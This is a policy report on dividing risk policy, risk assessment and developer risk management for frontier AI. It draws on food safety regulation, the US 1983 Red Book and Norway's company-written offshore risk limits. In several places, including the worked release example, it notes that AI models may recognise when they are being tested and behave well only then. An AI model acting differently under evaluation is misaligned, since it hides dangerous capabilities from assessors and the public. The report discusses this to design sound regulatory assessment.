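# Dividing risk policy, risk assessment and risk management between governments, regulators and AI developers

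## What are the three roles, and what does separating them mean?

Regulating a dangerous technology involves three jobs: deciding how much risk society will accept, judging how much risk a particular activity poses, and keeping that risk down from day to day. One organisation can do all three, or a government, an expert body and a company can take one each. Food regulators wrote down a formal division of these jobs between the late 1990s and the early 2000s. The division for frontier AI is still largely undecided.

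"Frontier AI" means the most capable AI systems of the day. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems, which can perform a wide range of tasks, unlike narrow systems that do one thing, such as reading X-rays. That breadth complicates regulation because nobody can list in advance everything that customers will do with a frontier model, whereas a drug company applies to sell a drug for a stated disease.

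Developers currently do much of this work themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such efforts were still voluntary in February 2026, though a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legal requirements. If a company writes its own framework and nobody checks it, the company sets the risk limit, runs the tests and judges the result.

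One obstacle to taking any of those jobs away from the company is *information asymmetry*, meaning that the developer knows more about its system's risks than the regulator does. The developer trained the model, ran the internal tests and can read the usage logs, while an outsider sees only what the developer shows it. Leaving the judgement to the developer for that reason would create a conflict of interest, because the developer earns money from a favourable answer.

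*Licensing* is a rule that an activity may not begin or continue without a regulator's permission. It mainly affects cases the regulator has not yet decided. A model awaiting a decision stays unreleased, whereas without licensing the developer can release it unless the regulator acts in time.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator's decisions come to favour the interests of the industry it oversees. Bribery is a crude form of it, but a regulator that hires its experts and gets its data from the industry may also come to share the industry's views without anyone behaving badly.

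### Risk and residual risk

Standards bodies define "risk" differently. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, defines it as a function of the probability and severity of an adverse health effect. *Risk management* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) guideline usually called ISO 31000, defines it much more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect may be good or bad. That definition covers both a late product launch and a model that helps someone make a weapon.

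Ziosi and colleagues think the wide definition is a poor fit for safety work on frontier AI. They give priority to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to safety in standards, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Risk has that narrower meaning here too.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after someone has taken measures against it. ISO's vocabulary of risk terms, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued unchanged in *Risk Management* (2022), notes that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". This matters more for a new technology than for an old one. A developer's figure for residual risk covers only the dangers that its staff thought of and managed to test for. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The public may then bear more risk than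 the developer has documented.

### Three meanings of "risk management"

The phrase "risk management" causes more confusion than any other in this subject, because two well-established traditions use it for different jobs.

ISO defines risk management as "coordinated activities to direct and control an organization with regard to risk". Setting the criteria, assessing the risk and treating it are parts of one process inside one organisation. Ziosi and colleagues divide the process for AI into five stages: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. A company can complete all five without involving a government, although the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows for criteria that come from laws and outside policies.

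In food safety, the risk manager is the state. The Codex Alimentarius Commission defines risk management as the process, distinct from risk assessment, of weighing policy alternatives in consultation with interested parties and then, if needed, selecting prevention and control measures. In a 2006 guide for national food officials, FAO/WHO (the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization) say that these officials generally play the role of "risk managers". They need to know how to commission a risk assessment and use its results, but not how to carry one out in detail.

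So the advice to "keep risk assessment apart from risk management" is standard doctrine to a food safety official but makes little sense to a corporate risk officer, who treats assessment as a step within management.

"Risk assessment" moves about as well. Codex assessors go through four steps:

- hazard identification: what in the food could cause harm
- hazard characterization: what kind of harm, and for chemicals how it grows with the dose
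- exposure assessment: how much of it people are likely to take in
- risk characterization: an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is in a given population

They stop there, whereas assessment in the ISO vocabulary includes a further step, evaluation, in which someone compares the estimate with the criteria and determines whether the risk is acceptable. A law that called for an "independent risk assessment" of a frontier model without specifying which tradition it followed would leave it unclear whether the assessor should only estimate the risk or also decide whether it is acceptable.

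In this report, *risk policy* is the public decision on how much risk of which harms is acceptable, and for what benefit. *Regulatory risk assessment* is a judgement of how large a risk is, made by a body independent of the developer and used to decide whether risk policy is met. *Developer risk management* is the developer's work to find, analyse, reduce and monitor the risks of its systems. "Risk management" on its own also means the developer's work, except where the report discusses food.

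| Task | ISO | Codex Alimentarius Commission | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the limit | Risk management (criteria) | Risk management | Risk policy |
| Estimate the risk | Risk assessment, within risk management | Risk assessment | Regulatory risk assessment; the developer also makes its own estimate |
| Compare the estimate with the limit | Risk assessment (evaluation) | Risk management | The regulator's use of the assessment |
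| Reduce the risk in practice | Risk treatment, within risk management | Risk management (choice of controls) | Developer risk management |

### Conceptual, functional and institutional separation

People who agree that the roles should be separate can still mean quite different things by it.

*Conceptual separation* means distinguishing the estimate of a risk from the judgment about whether that risk is acceptable. "The chance of a disaster is 2%" and "2% is too much" are different statements, and evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other. A single official can keep them separate in writing with very little effort, but this doesn't stop an official who wants the model released from understating the risk.

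*Functional separation* assigns the tasks to different staff or puts them under different procedures. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003) call for it to protect the scientific integrity of the assessment, avoid confusion over who does what, and reduce conflicts of interest. For food additives, for example, an expert committee assesses the additive and a separate committee recommends the standard. The expert committee is to leave the consequences for trade out of its reports. The standards committee may endorse a maximum level of use only after the experts have completed an assessment and set a health-based value, and it has to say so openly when it relies on legitimate factors other than the science.

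Functional separation does not strictly require different people. FAO's *Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 2006 guide, allows countries with few staff to have the same officials do both risk assessment and risk management, provided that they carry out the assessment separately and it meets the usual tests of objectivity and documentation. This practical concession may be generous, because officials who will have to defend a decision have a reason to prefer estimates that support it.

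*Institutional separation* assigns the tasks to different organisations, as the European Union does for food. Article 6 of *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* requires risk assessment to be independent, objective and transparent, and requires risk managers to take into account its results and other legitimate factors. In *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management*, the European Food Safety Authority describes itself as the risk assessor and names the European Commission, the member states' authorities and the European Parliament as the risk managers.

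The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles both risk assessment and risk management. EHN's *FDA food safety* compares the US and EU systems on bisphenol-A, a chemical used in some plastics. EFSA assessed it three times and found greater harm to health in the last assessment, while the FDA reviewed studies over the years and continued to hold that its uses were safe. This one case doesn't show that the agencies' structure caused the difference, since their scientists may have interpreted the studies differently. EHN's narrower complaint, that it is unclear how the FDA reaches its decisions, is easier to accept. When an agency with both roles issues a single conclusion, outsiders may be unable to tell whether its scientists found the harm small or its officials found it tolerable.

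Assessors and managers can still talk to each other under any of these arrangements. The Codex Alimentarius Commission treats this interaction as essential, because the manager has to frame the question and the assessor may find that it cannot be answered as framed.

The food model also has a gap when applied to AI. Food law mainly separates two public functions, the scientist's and the official's. With frontier AI, the separation of both from the developer also matters, because an assessor can be fully independent of the ministry and still depend on the company for its facts. Food assessors face this problem too. EFSA has no laboratories and generates no new research. FAO lists unpublished toxicity studies by a chemical's manufacturer among the normal sources for an assessment, and adds that manufacturers often agree to supply data only in confidence.

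### A worked release decision

A simple example shows what each role contributes. Suppose a developer has a new model ready. If the model is safe, it brings society a benefit B of $10bn, and if not, it causes a harm H of $990bn and no benefit. Let p be the probability of the harm. The numbers are invented, and real harms vary in size.

Release is worthwhile on average when the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit:

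p × H < (1 − p) × B

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (B + H) < B, and so

p < B / (B + H) = 10 / (10 + 990) = 1%.

The expected net gain from release is $10bn minus p times $1,000bn. Each percentage point of risk costs society an expected $10bn, so a 1% risk reduces the net gain to zero.

Choosing the weights and the limit is risk policy. The 1% is a risk acceptance criterion, a stated limit above which a developer must reduce the risk or stop. The $990bn and the limit depend on decisions that the algebra can't settle: how much a death counts, whether harm abroad counts as much as harm at home, and whether a 1% chance of losing $990bn is worse than a certain loss of $9.9bn. A government might well decide that it is worse and set the limit lower.

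Whose losses H includes matters just as much. If the developer would collect the whole $10bn but could lose at most $90bn before going bankrupt, its private limit is 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%. The developer could then act sensibly in its own interest while running ten times the risk that society would accept. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) makes the political version of this point, arguing that the acceptability of risks to human rights is a value judgement in which affected groups should have a say, and which regulators with political legitimacy should make or at least guide.

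Estimating p is risk assessment. Suppose the developer estimates it at 0.5% and the independent assessor at 2%. Releasing the model would then bring an expected net gain of $5bn by the developer's estimate, but an expected net loss of $10bn by the assessor's. If the developer held all three roles, it would release the model, and nobody would find out that another estimate was possible.

With the roles divided, things go differently:

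- The government does nothing. It set the limit at 1% before it knew what either estimate would be, and a disagreement about p is no reason to revise it.
- The assessor reports 2%, together with its evidence and its doubts. It does not add that the model is too useful to hold back, or that 2% is outrageous.
- The regulator compares 2% with 1% and finds that the model does not meet the policy. If there is a licensing rule, it withholds permission. If there is none, it needs some other legal power to stop the release.
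- The developer can contest the estimate or lower the risk.

The developer can legitimately contest the estimate. It may have run tests that the assessor never saw, in which case 0.5% could be the better number, but it would need to share the tests to show this. It might present them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Averaging the two estimates would be a poor substitute for evidence, and the midpoint, 1.25%, would still be over the limit.

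Lowering p is risk management. The developer could train a dangerous ability out of the model, restrict who may use it, or monitor more closely for misuse. It has to cut the assessor's estimate of p by more than half, and the assessor then estimates p again. The developer chooses the safeguards because it knows the system and bears the consequences of engineering mistakes. Safeguards can also reduce the benefit. If restricted access lowered B to $8bn, the break-even probability would fall to about 0.8%, and a government that had set its limit using the old figures might want to revisit them.

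Buying insurance would not reduce the risk to the public, because p and H would stay the same. The Bureau of Indian Standards text counts sharing a risk with another party as a form of risk treatment, which it is for the company. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm.

### Where the lines blur

The example is simpler than any real case, starting with H, which combines factual estimates with a value judgment. Experts can estimate how many people a cyberattack on a hospital network would hurt and how long the repairs would take, but the dollar value of an injury is not a question for experts. The assessor could sensibly report harm in natural units, such as deaths and days of lost service, and the government could set the dollar value of each. But the factual estimates alone can decide the outcome. If H were $490bn,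 the limit would be 2%, exactly the assessor's estimate. If H were $1,990bn, the limit would be 0.5%, and even the developer's own estimate would only just meet it. An assessor free to choose H can therefore change the limit a lot without changing the policy.

Assessment also overlaps with management. The Codex Alimentarius Commission has its risk managers ask assessors, where necessary, how the risk would change under different control measures. AI developers would find such advice useful too, but an assessor that tells a developer which safeguard to install will later have to judge whether that safeguard works, and will have a stake in finding that it does.

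The hardest case is caution about p. Suppose the model behaved well in every test. If its good behaviour carries over to real use, the assessor puts p at 0.4%. If the model merely recognised that it was being tested, the assessor puts p at 3.6%. Giving the two explanations equal weight produces the 2% in the example, and the assessor would have to be more than 81% confident in the first to get p below 1%. How much weight each explanation deserves is a scientific question, though there is little data to answer it. An assessor who reports 3.6% "to be on the safe side" is instead deciding that wrongly releasing a dangerous model is worse than wrongly holding back a safe one. The government may already have allowed for that when it set the limit. In that case, caution is counted twice, and nobody can tell how strict the rule is.

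Food risk assessment has long involved some policy and subjective judgement, which FAO acknowledges is inevitable because scientists have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions. To set an acceptable daily intake for a chemical, they commonly take the dose at which the most sensitive relevant animal tests show no adverse effect and divide it by 100. One factor of ten is there because people may be more sensitive than animals, and the other because some people are more sensitive than others. FAO classes this as a choice based on values, and competent bodies can choose differently when looking at the same problem. For methylmercury in fish, American assessors had two large studies and relied on the one that gave the stronger evidence, and officials applied a tenfold margin. The international expert committee combined both studies, used a factor of 6.4, and recommended a somewhat higher intake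 limit.

In food regulation, officials settle the value-laden choices in advance in a risk assessment policy (rules on how assessors handle missing data, uncertainty and choice of method), and scientists take the lead on the technical ones. The Codex Alimentarius Commission makes the risk manager, not the assessor, responsible for resolving how any remaining uncertainty affects the decision. In the AI example, the assessor would give the public authority the 0.4% and 3.6% figures and its reasons for the weights, and the authority would have to say in its own name how cautious to be.

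## How far should risk assessors be kept apart from decision-makers?

The term "risk assessment policy" came from a US debate about chemicals, twenty years before food regulators wrote it into their principles. During the 1970s, US agencies began to focus on substances that might cause cancer after years of low exposure, and several of their decisions led to public disputes. In 1977 the FDA moved to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after rats that ate large amounts of it developed bladder tumours. US food law barred additives that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. Congress then passed a law that kept saccharin on sale.

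Some critics thought officials were letting their policy aims distort the science, and wanted someone else to do the scientific work. Congress ordered a study of the idea, which the National Research Council published as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), known as the Red Book. Its 14-member committee, drawn from universities, industry, a trade union and elsewhere, advised agencies to keep assessment and policy clearly apart in their reasoning but leave the assessors where they were.

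A separate body of scientists would probably have done little to solve the saccharin problem. That problem was one of risk policy, because Congress had in effect set the limit at zero and then disliked the result. The committee asked whether moving assessors to a separate body would help when the science itself was in dispute.

### Gaps in the data

The committee divided risk assessment into much the same four steps that the Codex Alimentarius Commission later used, but with dose-response assessment instead of hazard characterization. The National Academies, the Research Council's parent body, have since called the 1983 report "seminal".

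At each step the assessor meets gaps in the evidence. The committee called the possible ways to fill a gap "inference options", and it argued that choosing among them can require both scientific judgement and policy. It used the term "risk assessment policy" to distinguish these choices from the wider social and economic ones that officials make when deciding what to do about a risk.

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one such choice. Suppose a high dose of a chemical gives tumours to 10% of test animals, people take in a thousandth of that dose, and people are as sensitive as the animals.

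- If risk falls in proportion to the dose, the human risk is 10% / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.
- If risk falls with the square of the dose, it is 10% / 1,000,000, or 1 in 10 million.
- If there is a safe threshold somewhere above the human dose, it is zero.

In a population of 200 million, these three assumptions give estimates of 20,000, 20 and zero extra cancers. Results from a test at a single high dose are consistent with all three. Anyone who picks the proportional rule because it protects more people is making policy, even if they are a scientist working separately from the officials.

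In the covering letter, Frank Press, the Research Council's chairman, wrote that the basic problem was incomplete data and that reorganising the assessors would not remedy it. Researchers had tested about 7,000 of more than five million known substances for the ability to cause cancer. About 1,500 substances had reportedly caused cancer in animals, some of them in doubtful studies, and scientists had definitely linked fewer than 30 agents to cancer in humans.

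### Four ways to organise the work

The committee compared four arrangements, using examples from the US agencies that regulated long-term health risks.

| Arrangement | Who assesses the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | The unit that also drafts the rules | The health standards directorate of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
| Separation inside the agency | A different office of the same agency | The Carcinogen Assessment Group of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
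| Separation outside the agency | Another organisation | The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which made assessments for OSHA |
| Scientific review panel | The agency, with outside scientists checking its work | The EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel on pesticides |

Agencies did not always separate risk assessors from decision-makers as their organisation charts showed. OSHA planned to have one office assess the risks of cancer-causing substances and another write the standards, but it was so short of staff that the same people did both.

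For the committee, formaldehyde was a test case for shared, outside assessment. In 1980 the Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for a joint panel on the chemical. The panel's 16 government scientists met three times and reported in six to seven months. They found that inhaled formaldehyde causes cancer in animals, and that none of the available studies of people ruled out a risk to humans. They estimated how the risk rose with the dose, but did not estimate the risk for any exposed group.

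The agencies then responded differently. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned a type of formaldehyde foam insulation in early 1982. The EPA declined to start regulating, OSHA declined to issue an emergency standard for workers, and the FDA did nothing because it judged exposure from the products it regulates to be very low.

The National Research Council committee did not count this as a failure of the panel, since agencies with different laws and exposures can reasonably respond differently to the same science. That is a good defence of the FDA but a weaker one of the EPA, whose position the committee found equivocal and poorly documented. As with the FDA and bisphenol-A, outsiders could not tell whether the EPA doubted the science or found the risk tolerable. Having a sound assessment from an outside panel did not make the agency explain its decision.

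Two reviews of old medicines suggest that public meetings and detailed reports make an assessment credible. In 1966 the FDA asked the Research Council to judge whether drugs approved before 1962 worked. About 30 panels met in private, and many of their reports were only a paragraph or two long. In 1972 the FDA set up 17 panels of its own to review medicines sold without a prescription. These panels met in public 522 times over nine years and reviewed 722 ingredients. Some of their reports ran to well over 1,000 pages.

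The FDA's staff gathered information for these later panels and often did much of the drafting, so the separation was weaker than in the private review. Manufacturers nevertheless accepted the panels' safety judgements almost without exception, and none overturned a judgement that the FDA's drug bureau supported. Documentation and public debate may therefore matter more than separation from decision-makers. But the committee acknowledged other explanations, such as that manufacturers had years to change their products and that the panels seldom threatened a major product. Manufacturers also accepted most of the private panels' verdicts.

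A more formal kind of independence began less well, when the FDA let a board of three outside scientists hear a dispute over the safety of aspartame, another sweetener. The parties argued at length about who should sit on the board and how it should work, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the FDA's commissioner rejected this, questioning the board's science and correcting its reading of the law. By giving an opinion on approval, the board had gone beyond estimating the risk and into the manager's decision, where its expertise was less relevant.

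The committee's conclusion that no arrangement had a clear advantage has been influential, but the evidence behind it is thin. The committee looked at a small number of offices, mostly as they worked in the 1970s, and chose not to study other countries because their institutions were too different. It had no accepted criteria for judging an agency's practice and relied heavily on its members' experience. It found no benefit from organisational separation, but this evidence is too limited to show that there is none.

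### Separating the reasoning without moving the assessors

There were two proposals for a separate body. A bill from Representative William Wampler would have created a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists. The council would have had 90 days to settle a disputed scientific question, and its decision would have bound the agency. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, wanted a panel of 15 part-time scientists under the National Academy of Sciences. The panel's findings would have been advisory, but agencies would have had to presume them valid until someone rebutted them.

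The committee rejected both proposals because it expected delays and thought regulators and assessors needed to talk to each other as new options came up. Critics added that an agency would still need its own scientists to understand the outside body's work. The more fundamental objection was that risk estimates involve policy choices, which the outside body would then be making. It would be deciding how cautious to be with other people's health, so it would need to be politically accountable, even though it was created to keep politics out of the assessment.

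Instead the committee recommended changes in procedure:

- Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, the agency should publish a detailed written assessment that distinguishes its scientific basis from its policy basis.
- An independent panel of scientists should review the assessment before any major action, and should put its criticism in writing.
- All federal agencies should follow common guidelines on inference options, with room to depart from them when the evidence in a case justifies it.
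- A permanent board should keep the guidelines up to date as the science changes.

The timing of the review matters because an agency that has announced a proposed rule has, in practice, already decided to act. The committee also wanted panels to review decisions not to regulate. This would be useful for frontier AI because, without licensing, a regulator's most important decision about a model may be to do nothing, and nobody has to write down the reasons for that.

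The committee was willing to leave assessors and decision-makers in the same organisation, but both worked for the public. It would have let company employees sit on review panels, but would have excluded anyone from reviewing a substance if they or their employer had a substantial interest in it or had taken a public position on its risks. Its conclusions do not support leaving the official judgement of a product to the company that sells it.

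### Rules before the estimate

The Codex Alimentarius Commission went further than the American committee, which had declined to recommend any particular arrangement. Under the Codex principles of 2003, risk assessment and risk management should be functionally separate, and risk managers should set risk assessment policy before an assessment begins, after consulting the assessors and other interested parties.

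If officials have to set the rules before seeing the data, they can still choose badly, but it is harder for them to choose an assumption for the answer it gives. In the tumour example, an official who has already seen the animal data knows that the proportional rule gives 20,000 cancers and the square rule gives 20, and so knows which rule would justify a ban.

The principles also require managers to give assessors a clear mandate. Assessors must quantify uncertainty as far as the science allows, explain how their assumptions affect the result, and record minority opinions. Managers then decide what the uncertainty means for the decision, and must openly explain how they did so. An assessor who hides a disagreement to make the report look tidier is taking over part of the manager's job.

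For a frontier model, a risk assessment policy might specify what assessors should assume when a model behaves well in tests but shows signs of recognising that it is being tested. In the release example, the assessor gave equal weight to risks of 0.4% and 3.6%. A public rule could fix those weights for every developer until better evidence was available, or require the assessor to report both figures without combining them. Developers could then object to the rule before any of them had a particular model at stake.

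Politics influences rules of this kind. According to the National Research Council, OSHA's 1980 guidelines on cancer reflected the outlook of its senior officials at the time, and their successors were soon considering changes that reflected their own. A new government is entitled to be more or less cautious than the old one. But if it changes the rules, the estimated risk can rise or fall without any new data, so assessors should state which version of the rules they used to produce a figure.

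Under its own rules, the Codex Alimentarius Commission is not to write a standard when there is evidence of a risk but the data are insufficient, though it should consider a softer text such as a code of practice. This is a policy choice about who bears the consequences when data are lacking. Data on the most serious risks from frontier AI are scarce, so an AI regulator that copied the rule would leave much of the field to voluntary codes.

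### A separate authority in Europe

The European Union moved its assessors into a separate organisation after a collapse of public trust. For years British officials had told people that beef was safe despite BSE, a fatal brain disease in cattle. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to humans. The crisis discredited scientific advice from bodies close to farming ministries and the food trade, and the EU set up the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002.

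When planning the authority, the European Commission chose not to give it power over decisions, partly to preserve democratic accountability. The American committee had used the same principle to argue for keeping assessors inside the agencies. Both wanted accountable officials to decide, but they disagreed on whether the scientists needed a separate employer. This was probably partly because the Americans were worried about disrupting agencies that more or less worked, while the Europeans were replacing a system that many people had stopped trusting.

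Disagreement over the weedkiller glyphosate has since tested the European arrangement. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November, EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a cancer hazard to people.

IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they used different evidence and weighed some of it differently. IARC relied on publicly available studies and considered commercial mixtures as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA concentrated on the active substance and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted. A common explanation, that IARC looks at hazard (whether something can cause cancer at all) while EFSA looks at risk at realistic exposures, accounts for only part of the disagreement, because EFSA's conclusion was also about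 hazard.

Separation made it clear that EFSA was responsible for the scientific opinion on glyphosate and politicians were responsible for the approval. After long disagreement among the member states, the Commission renewed the approval in 2017 for five years. In 2023 EFSA reported no critical areas of concern, the member states did not reach the required majority for or against, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years on its own responsibility. A government could vote against renewal because it wanted less pesticide use, without having to claim that the toxicology was wrong.

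The arrangement did not end scientific disputes or make people trust the assessor. Much of the criticism of EFSA concerned its use of industry studies that outsiders could not read. The EU responded with a transparency law, which has applied since 2021. Companies must now notify EFSA of the studies they commission for an application, which makes it harder to withhold an unfavourable one unnoticed. EFSA also publishes the studies it receives, except for confidential parts. An AI assessor that depends on a developer's tests would face the same suspicion and would have good reason to ask for the same rules.

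### Independence and the wrong question

The argument for giving assessment and decision-making to different people, and not only to different parts of a report, rests on *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports a conclusion one already wants. An official who has promised a ban, or who fears the cost of one, can bias an assessment without falsifying anything, just by finding the convenient study slightly more convincing. The National Research Council committee had doubts about reorganisation, but it warned that the mere perception of such influence can make an assessment lose its credibility and a decision its legitimacy.

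Critics answered that no assessor could keep to pure science. *The Role of Scientists in Risk Assessment* (Brown and Goble, 1990) lists their objections: assessors have values, officials press them for hard facts, and real cases do not move in an orderly way from assessment to management. Defenders replied that nobody had proposed total separation. Brown and Goble supported the concept of separation, but conceded that some steps mix scientific and other judgements too thoroughly to be separated. In their view, risk assessors are essential to those steps but are not acting as scientists when they perform them. This seems right, and it supports the American committee's demand that a written assessment should say which parts are scientific and which are not.

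An assessor who is cut off from the decision may also answer a question nobody needs answered. The history of the pesticide ethylene dibromide (EDB), which Brown and Goble studied, complicates this objection to separation. The EPA's initial assessment in 1977 was meant only to establish whether EDB was dangerous enough to deserve a closer look, so it covered the main uses and the kinds of harm, with very little calculation. By 1980 the agency had to decide whether to ban EDB. The new assessment estimated cancer risks from food, from air during spraying and from skin contact with milling machinery, and recommended ending three major uses.

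That assessment left out groundwater. The largest agricultural use of EDB was injecting it into soil, and the 1980 document would have let this continue with restrictions. In the summer of 1983, investigators found alarming concentrations in groundwater in Georgia, Florida, California and Hawaii. By September, the EPA had a revised assessment that included groundwater and had issued an emergency suspension of soil use. By February 1984, it had cancelled all the major uses.

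These assessors worked for the agency and followed its questions closely. This served the agency well for most purposes, because each assessment was as detailed as the decision required. Brown and Goble could only guess why groundwater was missing. They pointed to the lack of monitoring data, the narrow scope of the 1977 document and the assessors' disciplines. They thought the lack of management options probably played a part too, because suddenly ending soil treatment would have been a serious problem for the agency. If so, closeness to the decision shaped what the assessors looked for. A more distant body might have been freer to ask about groundwater, although it would have had the same poor data.

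The Research Council came back to these objections twice. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that an assessment should start from the decision it is meant to inform, and that affected people should help to frame the question as well as comment on the answer. It proposed repeated rounds of analysis and deliberation, so that what people learned in one could change the other. This approach does more than the Red Book's to keep assessors from answering the wrong question. But it is slower, and a well-funded company can usually attend more meetings than the people who live near its factory.

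The Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009) added structure to the same idea by recommending an initial planning stage. Managers, assessors and other interested parties would settle what options were available and what information the assessment had to provide to help choose among them. The assessors would then do the technical work. The report kept the 1983 conceptual distinction between risk assessment and risk management, and warned that managers' preferences must not improperly influence the results. It also asked agencies to state their default assumptions openly and set standards for departing from them.

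Managers can therefore do much to shape the question an assessor answers without influencing the estimate. In a frontier AI case, officials might ask whether a proposed safeguard would bring the risk of misuse below the public limit, and then leave the assessor alone until it published its answer. The EDB case suggests that the assessor should also be free to examine dangers the officials did not ask about, including those whose discovery would be expensive for them.

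## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

To decide whether a risk is acceptable, somebody must compare the assessor's estimate with a limit. A public body sets that limit in most dangerous industries, but Norway leaves much of this to its offshore oil companies, which write their own risk acceptance criteria. Two Norwegian researchers have argued that this is a mistake.

Abrahamsen and Aven (2012), in *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, analysed the practice with expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker weighs each outcome by its probability and by how good or bad it would be for that decision-maker. The argument goes roughly like this:

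1. A company chooses the limit that is best for the company.
2. A major accident usually costs society more than it costs the company.
3. The same cut in risk is therefore worth less to the company than to society.
4. A criterion is absolute, in the sense that a company that fails it has to take further measures. A company that writes its own will tend to choose one that demands only the measures it wanted anyway.
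5. Criteria written by industry will therefore not, in general, serve society as a whole. If there are to be criteria, the authorities should write them.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020), in *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), an evaluation for Norway's offshore safety regulator, call the extra harm a negative externality, meaning that it falls on people other than the one who decides. They write that society therefore has to make clear what the minimum level of safety is.

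Suppose a safety measure costs $50m a year and cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by 0.0005, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The disaster would cost society $500bn, but the company would lose at most $50bn because bankruptcy caps its loss, as in the release example.

- Value of the measure to society: 0.0005 × $500bn = $250m a year
- Value of the measure to the company: 0.0005 × $50bn = $25m a year

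The company declines the measure, which leaves it $25m a year better off but denies society an expected net gain of $200m a year. If the company also sets the risk limit, it can choose 1 in 1,000 and truthfully report that it complies. An authority acting for society would set the limit at 1 in 2,000, and the company would have to buy the measure. Heavier fines would not change the company's decision, because the measure would pay for itself only if the company had $100bn at stake, and it has only $50bn to lose.

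This is true only in general, because managers who dread bankruptcy may pay more than $25m a year to make it less likely. In this example, though, they would have to count the loss at twice its dollar value to buy the measure. A bigger weakness is that the argument assumes the authority acts in its citizens' interests. A government that relies partly on oil taxes may choose a looser limit than its citizens would, though voters can replace that government, which they can't do with an oil company's board.

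### Norway's company-written limits

*Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*, a rule from the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil), requires operators to set upper limits on the risks of harm to people on a facility, acute pollution and damage to third parties. Offshore, they must also set a limit on the risk of losing main safety functions. A company that meets its limits must still consider reducing the risk further, and it may not use a risk calculation to excuse itself from a specific safety requirement.

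The limits companies chose were not obviously lax. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) gives examples from operators on the Norwegian continental shelf. One limit was an average of fewer than 10 worker deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is a yearly risk of 1 in 5,000 for somebody exposed for 2,000 hours a year. For the most exposed member of the public, the limit was 1 in 100,000 a year. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set maximum tolerable risks of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, so on paper the companies' limits were five times stricter for workers and ten times stricter for the public.

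This is a problem for Abrahamsen and Aven, though a smaller one than it seems. The British figures are upper limits, and a company within them must still reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far too much for what they achieve. A limit's strictness also depends on how easily companies can meet it. *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, a presentation by Ersdal, an official of the Norwegian regulator, says that companies carry out many risk analyses to check them against the criteria even when the results will clearly fall well within them. A limit that companies meet so easily does not change their behaviour. Ersdal also says that a weak criterion is the right choice from a business perspective, because an accident will often harm society more than the company.

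Norway's accident record cannot settle who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Offshore safety there has improved greatly over 40 years, but Haugen (2021), in slides for the regulator, points out that many things changed at once and nobody can run a randomised experiment on a national oil industry. He also doubts that comparing Norway with other countries helps much, because its system is fairly unusual.

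The regulator has since looked at four ways to change the rules, which Aven, Metcalfe and colleagues (2023), in *Risikoakseptkriterier* ("Risk acceptance criteria"), set out in detail:

- **General goals.** The state stops requiring numerical criteria and supervises how well companies understand and reduce their risks. Companies may still use criteria if they find them useful.
- **Some public criteria.** The state writes a few criteria itself and drops the general duty on companies to write their own.
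- **The present system, improved.** Companies go on setting criteria but have to justify their form and level.
- **Stricter requirements.** The state says explicitly how strict the companies' criteria must be and tightens them over time. Companies submit them for approval with their plans for developing a field.

Aven and colleagues scored the four options on qualities such as transparency, flexibility and continuous improvement. None came out clearly ahead, and they declined to pick one because that would mean deciding how much each quality matters. They thought companies would probably prefer the first option, since it leaves them the most freedom. It also depends most on trust that companies want the same level of safety as the state does. The fourth relies less on trust, but it could turn into a game about numbers, and for new technology, companies and the state might not agree on the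 figure to compare with the limit.

Aven argued in 2012 that authorities should write any criteria, but by 2023 had co-authored a review that did not recommend this. The two positions are compatible, because the 2012 paper was about who should write the criteria if there are any, and Aven had long doubted that there should be. Aven and Vinnem (2004) had proposed an approach to offshore risk analysis with no preset limits, in which cost-effectiveness "in a wide sense" guides decisions. But someone still has to decide whose costs count in a cost-effectiveness test. In the example above, the measure is cost-effective when judged by society's losses but not when judged by the company's.

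### Limits set by public bodies

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. Companies then have to show that their products or plants are safe enough.

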